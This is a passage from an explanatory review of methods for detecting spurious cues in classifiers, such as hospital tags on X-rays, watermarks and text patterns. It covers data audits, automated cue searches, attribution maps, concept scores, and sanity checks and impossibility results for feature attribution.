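3. Measure detectability as MI(*A*; *Â*), which is how much those predictions reveal about the true attribute.
4. Rank the attributes, and ask experts whether those that score high on both measures are legitimate evidence or flaws in the data.

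In the X-ray example, half the patients are ill, so the uncertainty about the diagnosis is one bit. Knowing whether a film has a tag reduces it to 0.47 bits, which gives the tag a utility of 0.53 bits. A printed tag is also easy to detect, so it would rank near the top.

In the second step, a predictor might use signs of the disease to predict that a film has a tag, without detecting the tag itself. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate predictors for ill and healthy patients when the disease affects the image. They don't do this when the inputs influence the outcome, as vital signs may influence death, because splitting patients by outcome can create associations that would not otherwise exist.

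They applied the audit to 25,331 images of skin lesions, some malignant and some benign. Images with missing records were left out.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

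The top three have nothing to do with cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. A network could recover the original height and width even after the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes how this can happen when one source is a cancer clinic that uses its own cameras and has rulers in many of its pictures, and the other is a general dermatology clinic.

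Utility scores are hard to interpret on their own, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much damage a cue could do. They added an artificial mark to the images, made it as useful as the real attributes, and trained a model. When they tested the model on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since the mark was perfectly detectable and its link with the answer was completely reversed.

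The audit also examined language that stigmatises patients in medical notes. For two of three tasks, the clinical specialty was a more useful cue than the patient's race or sex. Yet a model that relies on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics patients in the data were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements. A model can learn from the fact that nobody took a patient's temperature, a cue that a doctor might not think to suspect.

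A high rank does not prove that a model uses the attribute, but *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that it reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts that biased trained models. An acceptance tester who cannot see the training data can still audit the test set. If the camera also predicts the diagnosis in the test set, a good score on that set cannot rule out reliance on the camera. But the audit covers only recorded attributes. The records for the skin images did not list rulers, so the audit could detect them only through a recorded attribute correlated with them, such as the year or the image size.

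### Searching for cues in text

*UNMASK* does not need recorded attributes, because a language model proposes the suspects. It works on text classifiers as follows:

1. A language model reads small batches of training texts, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. The tool repairs faulty programs and merges duplicates.
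3. It keeps patterns that are statistically associated with an answer in one part of the data and again in another part, then selects the top ten.
4. It looks at texts where the pattern is present but the associated answer is wrong, and checks whether the classifier gives that answer unusually often. This is a subgroup comparison.
5. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. The short program confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
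6. If the classifier's probability for the associated answer falls reliably, the tool reports that the classifier relies on the pattern.

The main experiment used classifiers that judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The tool narrowed 625 candidate patterns to ten. It confirmed nine of them for BERT, an older language model, and six for its successor RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of the associated answer are three times as high when the pattern is present.

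| Pattern | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Drop in BERT's probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence more than 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.3 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "And" or "but" in first, "never" or "always" in second | Contradicts | 3.4 | 6.7 points | BERT only |
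| "Always" or "every" in first, "never" or "no" in second | Contradicts | 10.0 | 7.4 points | Neither |

The pattern with the strongest statistical link to an answer was the only one that the tool confirmed for neither model. The researchers take this as evidence that models do not exploit every correlation in their data, but the pattern is a poor example because the tool may have missed a real cue. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by about as much as removing some of the confirmed patterns did, and it occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the tool may have had too few texts to establish the effect.

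The tool did better on a check for false alarms. In film reviews, the ten selected patterns were all sentiment words such as "terrible" and "superb". Across two datasets, the tool tested the 13 patterns that were common enough and confirmed none as spurious cues. Removing the words while preserving the review's sentiment changed BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average.

For toxic comments, it confirmed all ten patterns on both models. Several were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which a moderator would not want a model to treat as toxic. The largest effect, a drop of 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Most people would not call this cue spurious, because insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. Someone who knows the task therefore still has to review the list to decide which patterns are spurious.

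### Suspects and realistic alterations

The main objection to behavioural tests is that testers must suspect the right cues and alter them realistically. Zech and colleagues illustrate the first difficulty. Their network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error. They noticed only later, when they looked through the images by hand, that the emergency scanners' films were stored with inverted colours. For the network that identified hospitals, an average of 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so it did not depend on one visible mark either. A tester who pasted tags onto films could find no problem with a model that recognises the hospital by its image processing.

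Unrealistic alterations can cause both kinds of error. A pasted tag may have sharper edges than a printed one, so a model that relies on printed tags might ignore it, while a sound model might react to any strange patch. DeGrave and colleagues' comparison with random patches helps with the second problem. In text, a rewrite can accidentally change the correct answer, as *UNMASK* found in six of the 100 accepted rewrites it checked.

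Occasionally a tester can prove that an alteration leaves the right answer unchanged. Tanaka and colleagues stretched the numerical values in their optimisation problems without changing the order of those values. Algorithms that only check which values are larger behave exactly as before, so any fall in a predictor's accuracy for them must come from a shortcut. Predictors that used only the order kept an R² of 0.66 on the stretched problems, although the ordinary held-out test had ranked them last. For algorithms that use the values themselves, stretching also changes the right answer, so a fall in accuracy does not prove that the predictor relied on a shortcut.

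Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that explanations will suggest which cues to test, as a heat map did for the copyright tag on horse pictures, or that automated searches will. On the toxic comments, *UNMASK* found six of the eight identities that human annotators had marked, missing "male" and "female". A simpler automated search based on single-word statistics found none of the eight and listed only insults. But *UNMASK* cannot find cues that a short program cannot express, such as topic or writing style, and G-AUDIT cannot find a cue that nobody recorded. To find such cues, a tester would need an explanation that draws attention to something nobody suspected.

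## Can explanations find a cue that nobody suspected?

Explanations revealed the copyright tag on the horse pictures, but that was a single success, and only blinded tests can measure how often explanations miss such cues. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran a blinded test with planted cues, using sound models for comparison. They concluded that explanations may be ineffective at detecting unknown cues. A reply from the same year disputed this conclusion, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 give reasons to doubt parts of both the conclusion and the reply.

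A cue is known if the tester suspects it before looking at any explanation, and unknown otherwise. It is visible if a person can point to it in the image, such as a hospital tag, and diffuse if it changes a large area without adding a distinct object, such as blur or a colour cast. Known, visible cues are the easiest to confirm, because a tester who suspects the tag can generate an explanation map for a tagged image and check whether the map highlights the tag. If a cue is unknown and diffuse, the tester doesn't know which images to explain and might not recognise the cue even in a faithful map.

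### An early test with background scenes

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network scored 97% on pictures of the backgrounds alone, which confirmed that it had learned to use them.

The researchers then compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two versions of the right answer. The first gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal. The maps' similarity to it ranged from 0.06 to 0.70, where 1 means identical. The second weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty scene, and similarity rose to between 0.78 and 0.98. The researchers took these higher scores as evidence that the maps had identified the cue. But the second comparison is lenient, because each method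 helps to define the answer it is compared with. VarGrad, for example, scored 0.08 on the first comparison and 0.98 on the second.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With three types of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background.

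According to the paper's abstract, participants failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the predictions. That describes the other faults in the study better than the spurious cue. People rejected a model trained on wrong labels because its predictions were visibly wrong. For the model that relied on the background, most participants said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, and two of the three median ratings were below the midpoint. The maps therefore seem to have raised some suspicion, but nobody rated the models without maps, so the size of the maps' effect is unknown.

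### Tags, stripes and blur

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues covered more kinds of explanation and distinguished known cues from unknown ones. The researchers used three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they added a cue to the training images of one class only. The cue was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

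The resulting models counted as faulty if they scored above 0.85 on the insertion test and as sound if they scored below 0.1. Faults should be easier to detect when comparing such extremes than in a model that relies on a tag only some of the time.

For attribution maps, the researchers calculated three measures of similarity:

- For a known cue, they compared the faulty model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high score is good.
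- For an unknown cue, they compared the faulty model's map with a sound model's map on images without the cue. A high score is bad, because the faulty model's maps would look normal.
- For false alarms, they compared the two models' maps on images with the cue. A high score is bad, because the sound model would seem to rely on the cue as well.

They treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the scores for hand X-rays. The first three methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation changes that calculation by discarding negative signals.

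| Method | Known tag | Known blur | Unknown tag | Unknown blur | False alarm, tag | False alarm, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The maps showed the known tag reasonably well but not the known blur. Even a tester who suspected blur and produced maps for a blurred film probably could not have confirmed from them that the model relied on it. Guided backpropagation scored best at highlighting the known tag but worst on the other two measures for the tag. Its maps look much the same whichever model it explains, so its good score for highlighting the tag is weak evidence that it detects reliance on the tag.

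The researchers also compared the sound model's maps of tagged images with the ideal map for a faulty model, one that relies on the tag. Although the sound model ignores the tag, the similarity was between 0.41 and 0.63 on the X-rays and between 0.73 and 0.81 on the dog photographs. With plain gradients, the sound dog model's maps matched the faulty model's ideal map slightly better (0.76) than the faulty model's own maps did (0.71).

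### Concept scores and training examples

To calculate concept scores, Adebayo and colleagues used a method called TCAV. The tester collects images that show a concept and trains a simple classifier to separate them from other images, using the network's internal activity *h*. The classifier's weights give a direction *v* that represents the concept. The sensitivity of class *k* to the concept is then

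*S* = ∇*f*ₖ(*h*) · *v*,

which measures how fast the model's score for the class rises as its internal activity moves in the direction of the concept. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six regions that doctors inspect to judge a child's bone age, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. The researchers tested these regions as concepts alongside the cues.

When the researchers included the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores of faulty and sound models differed significantly, but they found no such difference for blur. When they looked only at the medical concepts, they could not tell the faulty models from the sound ones for any cue. Reliance on tags, for example, does not seem to produce an unusual score for the wrist. The researchers conclude that concept scores produce fewer false alarms than attribution maps, but testers must first think of testing for tags.

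They also tried a program that proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. It isolated the tag as a segment in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

For training-example rankings, they estimated the influence of a training image *xᵢ* on a test image *x*ₜ as

*I*(*x*ₜ, *xᵢ*) = −∇ℓ(*x*ₜ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*xᵢ*),

where ℓ is the model's error on an image, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to change that error, and *H* describes how the training error curves around the trained model. The result approximates how much the error on the test image would change if the training image had counted for more.

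When the test image contained the cue, faulty models had more images with that cue near the top of the ranking. This was true even for blur, so the rankings did better on diffuse cues than the maps or the concept scores. But a tester has to start from an image that contains the cue. A common quality check for rankings, which counts how many of the top training images belong to the same class as the test image, made the faulty models look better than the sound ones. A model that relies on a tag found in only one class will tend to do well on this check.

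### What 200 people decided

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, on the same scale from 1 to 5. They told only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The table gives the median ratings, and an asterisk marks results that the researchers report as statistically significant.

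| Explanation | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, sound model | Informed, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Training-example rankings | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

Only informed people with concept scores rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. A warning alone did not help, since informed people without explanations rated the faulty model higher than the sound one. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is effective for human users when the cue is unknown, and that only concept scores are effective when it is known and visible.

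### How far the results support that conclusion

The measure for unknown cues assumes a tester who doesn't suspect the cue and has no images that contain it. But a tester may have images that contain a cue without suspecting it. Nobody suspected the copyright tag on the horse pictures, but a fifth of the pictures had one, and the maps highlighted it. A hospital that prints tags on its films is in a similar position. For such a tester, the first measure is more relevant than the second, and the maps did fairly well on it for visible cues. The tester would then have to recognise the tag as a problem and tell it from a false alarm.

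Even for testers without images of the cue, the results are less bad than the conclusion suggests. When the cue was a tag, three of the four attribution methods gave maps for faulty and sound models that were only weakly similar on the researchers' own scale, with scores between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three tasks. The maps therefore differed even though the tag was absent. Only guided backpropagation, which scored 0.64 to 0.75, fits the description of a method whose maps look normal for a faulty model.

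But a difference is useful only if a tester can interpret it, and an acceptance tester has just one model, with no sound version to compare it with. The low scores also might not reflect the fault, because two sound models trained from different random starting points might produce weakly similar maps too. The measure compares faulty models with sound ones and gives no baseline for this ordinary variation, so it is unclear whether the maps contain a usable warning.

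The participants' ratings also show mixed results rather than complete failure. Without explanations, uninformed participants gave both models a median rating of 4. With either maps or concept scores, the faulty model's median fell to 3 and the sound model's stayed at 4. If a buyer accepted only models rated 4 or higher, the typical participant with either kind of explanation would have made the right decision about both models. Training-example rankings lowered both medians to 3, which looks like general caution rather than detection of the fault.

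A median of 3 means the typical participant was still undecided, but an acceptance test has to end in a decision to accept or reject. The medians also don't show how many people would have passed the faulty model, which a buyer needs to know to estimate how often cues would be missed. The explanations probably made unsuspecting people more doubtful of the faulty model without giving them enough reason to reject it. The participants were also working with images of dogs, and half had little or no familiarity with machine learning. Radiologists looking at maps of X-rays might do better, or they might be more easily reassured by a map that includes the lungs.

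### A classifier in place of the reader

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues asked in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* whether explanations contain information that people overlook about an unknown cue. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that takes one explanation at a time and predicts whether it came from a faulty or a sound model.

For each cue, the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind and was tested on the remaining 30 of each kind with new images. This design addresses the earlier study's missing baseline, because the classifier has to find a difference that persists across many models rather than the quirks of one pair.

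The theory behind the score comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average error in bits is

error ≈ 1 − *D*(*P*_sound, *P*_faulty),

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. If sound and faulty models produce the same range of explanations, *D* is 0 and the classifier can only guess. If their explanations never overlap, *D* is 1 and the classifier makes no errors. Real classifiers fall short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

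The images came from two computer-generated collections, one of flat shapes and one of three-dimensional objects. The cues were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and random noise spread over the whole image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on images without the cue, because these correspond to the hardest case in the earlier study.

| Cue | Explanation | Flat shapes, cue's class | Flat shapes, other classes | 3D objects, cue's class | 3D objects, other classes |
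|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Attribution maps | 83.7% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Square | Training examples | 93.7% | 86.0% | 81.7% | 61.5% |
| Square | Concepts | 64.5% | 57.8% | 53.2% | 56.2% |
| Noise | Attribution maps | 85.7% | 61.0% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Noise | Training examples | 88.4% | 70.7% | 90.8% | 64.5% |
| Noise | Concepts | 65.0% | 65.2% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

The classifier could use a map of a three-dimensional object with no cue in it to predict almost perfectly whether the model had learned to rely on noise. People saw no obvious sign of this reliance in the same maps. The weak similarity that Adebayo and colleagues measured may therefore have contained real information about the fault.

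Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures. They invented an ideal method, whose maps always highlight the right thing, and a useless one, whose maps are random noise. On the measure for known cues, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the random maps 0.965. The classifier separated the two methods clearly, with 82.3% accuracy for the ideal maps and 51.2% for the random ones. But the images were very simple drawings, and the flaw may matter less for the X-rays used by Adebayo and colleagues, who found almost no similarity between random images of that size.

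The reply does not show that an acceptance tester could find an unknown cue. The classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models known to rely on the same cue it was meant to detect. To build such a classifier, a tester would already have to know the cue, and could then run an insertion test with much less effort. Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested on the same cue. Their results would be more useful if they showed that a classifier trained on squares and stripes could also recognise reliance on noise.

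The classifier may also have detected differences in the maps that came from the training data rather than from reliance on the cue, because the faulty models learned from images with the cue and the sound models learned from a clean set. A fairer comparison would include models that had seen the cue just as often but had no reason to use it.

### Maps that highlight whatever stands out

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs. In the first, they added a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a spurious cue. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. The table gives each network's AUC.

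| Training data | Tested with watermark linked to dogs | Tested with balanced watermarks | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark linked to dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced watermarks | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first network clearly relied on the watermark, since its score fell when the watermark no longer indicated a dog. Yet its attribution maps hardly differed from the second network's. With five attribution methods, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance in both networks when a watermark was present. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the network had learned from linked or balanced watermarks accounted for 2% or 3%.

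A tester who rejected every model whose map highlighted the watermark would raise false alarms, rejecting the sound network along with the faulty one. Clark and colleagues think the maps mostly highlight whatever is conspicuous in the image. To test this, they stored the same photographs with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks were about as accurate as before, but with three of the five methods the watermark now lowered the importance of its area, at least for networks that had seen watermarks in training. A tester using those methods could miss the cue because of how the image file encodes brightness.

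The researchers used the same relevance propagation settings that had highlighted the copyright tag on the horse pictures, and they suggest that the tag may have appeared in those maps because it was conspicuous. Conspicuousness can't fully explain the horse result, because the deep network's maps for the same collection highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag changed the older classifier's answer.

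The networks in the cat and dog experiment relied only partly on the watermark. A model that used only the watermark would have scored 0.50 on the balanced test, but the faulty network scored 0.79. Stronger reliance might be easier to see in the maps. In the 2022 study, where the faulty models relied heavily on their cues, their maps of hand X-rays were closer to the ideal tag map than those of sound models. The maps of dog photographs differed little between faulty and sound models, as in Clark and colleagues' results.

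Some apparent false alarms may also be correct. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an emotion classifier trained on recordings in which coughs served as a spurious cue. The explanations located the coughs well, with an AUC of 0.92. But in one example with an added cough, the explanation for a normally trained classifier also gave the cough some weight. The researchers think the cough did affect this classifier's scores somewhat, because its training data probably contained few coughs. Similarly, Clark and colleagues found that explanations gave watermarks the most importance in networks trained without any watermarks. An explanation map doesn't show whether a model has learned to rely on a feature or is only reacting to something unfamiliar.

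### Diffuse cues in newer experiments

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues tested a diffuse cue by darkening half of the animal pictures in a dataset and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. A network trained on these scored 0.97 on similar images and 0.64 when brightness no longer indicated the answer. The researchers then separated each image into hue, lightness and saturation and measured how much importance each of five methods assigned to lightness. With four of the methods, this depended on how bright the test image was and hardly at all on the training data. The fifth, deconvolution, gave extra weight to lightness in darkened and brightened images only for the network that had learned the cue. This hints that some maps can show a diffuse cue, but a tester would first have to think of separating out lightness.

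In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found that diffuse cues are also harder to correct. They placed pictures of clothes on unrelated backgrounds and added a coloured patch, a matching background scene or a colour cast over the whole image. Training on the garment alone reduced reliance on patches and backgrounds, but helped less with the colour cast because the garment was tinted too. The same overlap limits attribution maps, since a map that highlights a tinted coat doesn't show whether the model uses the coat's shape or its tint.

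Clustering maps could in principle help with both unknown and diffuse cues, because it looks for patterns across many images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy, the clustering method that had grouped the horse pictures, on five tasks. Most of the datasets had only 1,000 images, and in the most extreme versions the cue agreed with the answer in 98% of the images.

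| Task | Cue | Could clustering separate images by the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | Yes, almost perfectly |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | In one of two versions, with many errors |
| Blond or not | Gender | No |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | Colour cast | Partly |
| Images of follicles | Size of the follicle | Partly |

The watermark result surprised the researchers, given the earlier success with copyright tags. Their watermark was in every picture and varied only in opacity, which made it less distinct than a tag that is either present or absent. In the version that worked, clustering assigned 30 unsmiling faces to a rare group that had ten true members, and only six of the 30 belonged there. Automatic grouping almost never gave usable results, so the researchers drew the groups by hand after trying many settings.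 Unlike an acceptance tester, they could check each attempt against the right answer. A tester who found no groups would not know whether that meant the model was sound.

The task was harder than an acceptance test in one respect, because Delzer and Bender wanted to label every image correctly so that they could repair the model, whereas a tester only needs to notice something suspicious. Clustering did reveal two possible cues that nobody had planned. Some tissue slides had a black bar across part of the image, and by chance these slides all belonged to one class. The pictures of blond and non-blond people clustered by background colour. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the models relied on either cue, but an insertion test could have shown this for the black bar.

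### Methods that do not start from a suspect

Several recent methods try to find cues without requiring the tester to guess them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the importance that many saliency maps give to each meaningful region of an image, such as sky or grass, and lists the totals in a table. This helps find cues whose position varies between images, which clustering by location can miss, and the method found cues that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. A cue must have its own region to be found this way, so the method would probably miss blur or a colour cast.

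Bacha and George (2025) combine attribution maps with training-example rankings in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. Their method highlights the parts of particular training images that most influenced a decision, so the tester doesn't have to work out what the top-ranked examples have in common. It revealed reliance on small patches that conventional attribution methods did not expose. But the tester needs the training data, which vendors may not share.

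*UNBOX* (2026) requires only the probabilities that a classifier outputs. A language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier scores the drawings. The language model then revises the description to raise the score for a chosen class. If the highest-scoring description for "disease" mentioned printed letters, a tester could suspect that the classifier relies on them without having seen a tagged film. The search can find only what a language model can describe and an image generator can draw, which may exclude subtle differences between scanners.

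Another method, counterfactual explanation, uses a generator to change an image as little as possible until the model changes its answer. An expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed as well. If a small alteration changes the model's answer from "healthy" to "disease" but a radiologist still sees the same healthy lungs, the model depends on something irrelevant. The expert doesn't have to name the cue in advance and can spot the error even if the cue is hard to describe.

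Delzer and Bender used such images to retrain their faulty models. On the blond faces, where clustering had failed, average accuracy across the four combinations of hair colour and gender rose from 72.7% to 79.1% in one version of the data and from 76.2% to 87.2% in the other. On tissue slides with a colour cast, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 78.7% in one version and did not improve in the other. The experiments don't show how well people would judge the altered images, because the "expert" was another network, trained on balanced data. The share of alterations that the expert considers legitimate could still serve as an acceptance measure, since a low share would indicate a fault before anyone had identified the cue.

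Studies with people have not always kept the cue secret. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked participants to find spurious concepts in two readable image models. The instructions explained what a spurious correlation is, gave the example of wolves and snow, and said the researchers had added some potentially spurious concepts to one model's list. These participants were in much the same position as the informed group in the 2022 study, so their answers can't show what an unsuspecting tester would notice.

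## Does a clean explanation show that a system is sound?

Testers who examine a model's explanations will often find nothing wrong. For example, the heat maps highlight the lungs and nobody has noticed a tag among the highlighted areas. This counts in the model's favour only if the explanations would probably have looked different for a model that relied on a spurious cue. They might have looked the same, because some methods give reassuring explanations of almost any model. Even when a cue does appear in an explanation, the person reading it may not object.

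*Lost in Context* (2024) gives an example of a clean map that misleads. The map highlights a sofa, the object in the picture, even though the surroundings (a lakeside or coast) influence the model's prediction. A tester who saw only the map would have no reason to investigate further.

### Maps of scrambled models

A tester can check whether a method's maps depend on the model by replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers. An X-ray network altered this way can no longer detect disease or tags. If the method still produces a heat map centred on the lungs, the map must come mostly from the image, perhaps from its edges and contrasts. The method could then produce much the same map for the tag reader.

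Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran checks of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some maps barely changed when they scrambled the model's weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which reviews this and similar findings, notes that such maps can still look plausible. In the 2022 study of tags, stripes and blur, guided backpropagation also produced much the same maps for faulty and sound models.

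A method that fails the check is useless as evidence of soundness, but one that passes may not be much better. The tag reader and the lung reader are both trained networks, and they probably resemble each other more than either resembles a network with random weights. A method could therefore respond to scrambling and still produce similar maps for the two readers. The check also requires access to the weights, which a vendor may refuse.

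### Explanations of untrained networks

The dead salmon in the title comes from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans in the usual way. They found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

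*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that explanations of AI systems have a similar problem. Attribution maps, sparse autoencoders and methods that trace a network's internal computation have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing, so an explanation of what it has learned must be wrong.

The proposed remedy is to test each explanation against an explicit alternative. The researcher chooses a score for the explanation, makes *B* randomised copies of the network, and applies the same method to each copy. If *k* of the copies score at least as well as the real network, then

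*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *B*).

A small *p* means the real network's score would be surprising if its training had made no difference. Twenty copies can be enough to meet the usual 5% threshold, since the smallest possible *p* is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers used to read a property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the randomised copies. This is probably because the words themselves carry much of the information, and some of it remains after passing through random layers.

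Some results pass the test. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They did clearly better on the final layers of a trained model than on those of copies with randomised layers, so training had contributed to the result.

A vendor might similarly offer a probe's results as evidence that an X-ray network has learned to recognise cloudy lungs. Cloudiness changes the pixels, so a probe might detect it in an untrained network too. Even if the probe did better on the trained network, that would show only that the network represents cloudiness. The network might still base its diagnosis on the tag.

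The choice of comparison network therefore matters. The paper calls comparison with a randomised network a low bar and suggests others, such as partly trained networks. An acceptance tester mainly needs to distinguish a sound model from one that relies on a spurious cue, so the most useful comparison would be with a network of the same design deliberately trained to rely on a tag.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

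Several incompatible explanations can also fit the same model. The paper illustrates this with a tiny model that has two internal parts, either of which can produce the answer alone. In a similar X-ray model, one part might detect cloudy lungs and the other a tag, and the model would answer "disease" if either were present.

Suppose that every diseased film in the test set has both cloudy lungs and a tag, and every healthy film has neither. Switching off either the lung detector or the tag detector alone then changes no answers, so a tester could conclude that the model works by detecting cloudy lungs or, equally well, by detecting tags. Both explanations are clean and correct about every film in the set. They are also equally simple, so the tester cannot choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

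An intervention can reveal reliance on a spurious cue. If the tester switches the tag detector on for a healthy film, the model outputs "disease", which shows that the tag alone is enough to produce that diagnosis. Pasting a tag onto the film should have the same effect. The tester in this example knows which two parts to manipulate, but finding the right interventions in a large network is an unsolved problem.

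The paper does not apply its demands to exploratory work, which generates hypotheses without testing them. Its criticisms therefore still allow testers to use heat maps to suggest cues for insertion tests, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse classifier. They apply more strongly to a tester who treats a clean map as a test the model has passed.

### When attribution is no better than guessing

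Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular attribution methods cannot reliably show how a model responds to a feature. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output for the input, minus its average output over a set of comparison inputs called the baseline.
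- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate effects of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, have both properties.

To illustrate the problem, suppose a model's only feature is the brightness of one spot on an X-ray, from 0 to 10, and the baseline gives every brightness equal weight. Because there is only one feature, any complete method must give it an attribution equal to the model's output minus its average output. The table compares three invented models on an X-ray where the spot's brightness is 5.

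| Model's estimated probability of disease | Output at 5 | Average output | Attribution | Output if brightness changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| B: 0% up to 4, rising steadily to 100% at 6 and above | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% or 100% |
| C: 50% between 3 and 7, otherwise 0% | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 50% |

Models A and B both get an attribution of zero, although A ignores the spot and B reverses its diagnosis after a small change in brightness. A tester who took zero as a clean result would pass model B. Models A and C get different attributions, although they behave identically for brightness near 5.

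The theorem extends this to models with many features. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in a feature. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, it contains a model of each kind with the same attribution for that feature. Any rule that looks only at the attribution must treat the two models alike. Its guaranteed performance therefore satisfies

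specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the lowest chance of flagging any model that responds to the feature, and specificity is the lowest chance of clearing any model that does not. Someone who ignored the explanation and flagged 70% of models at random would have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, which is just as good.

This result is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that the methods fail on most models people actually train. It also concerns small changes to a feature that can take many values. If a model's only feature were a tag that is either present or absent, and the baseline included both cases, a complete method would give the tag zero attribution exactly when it made no difference.

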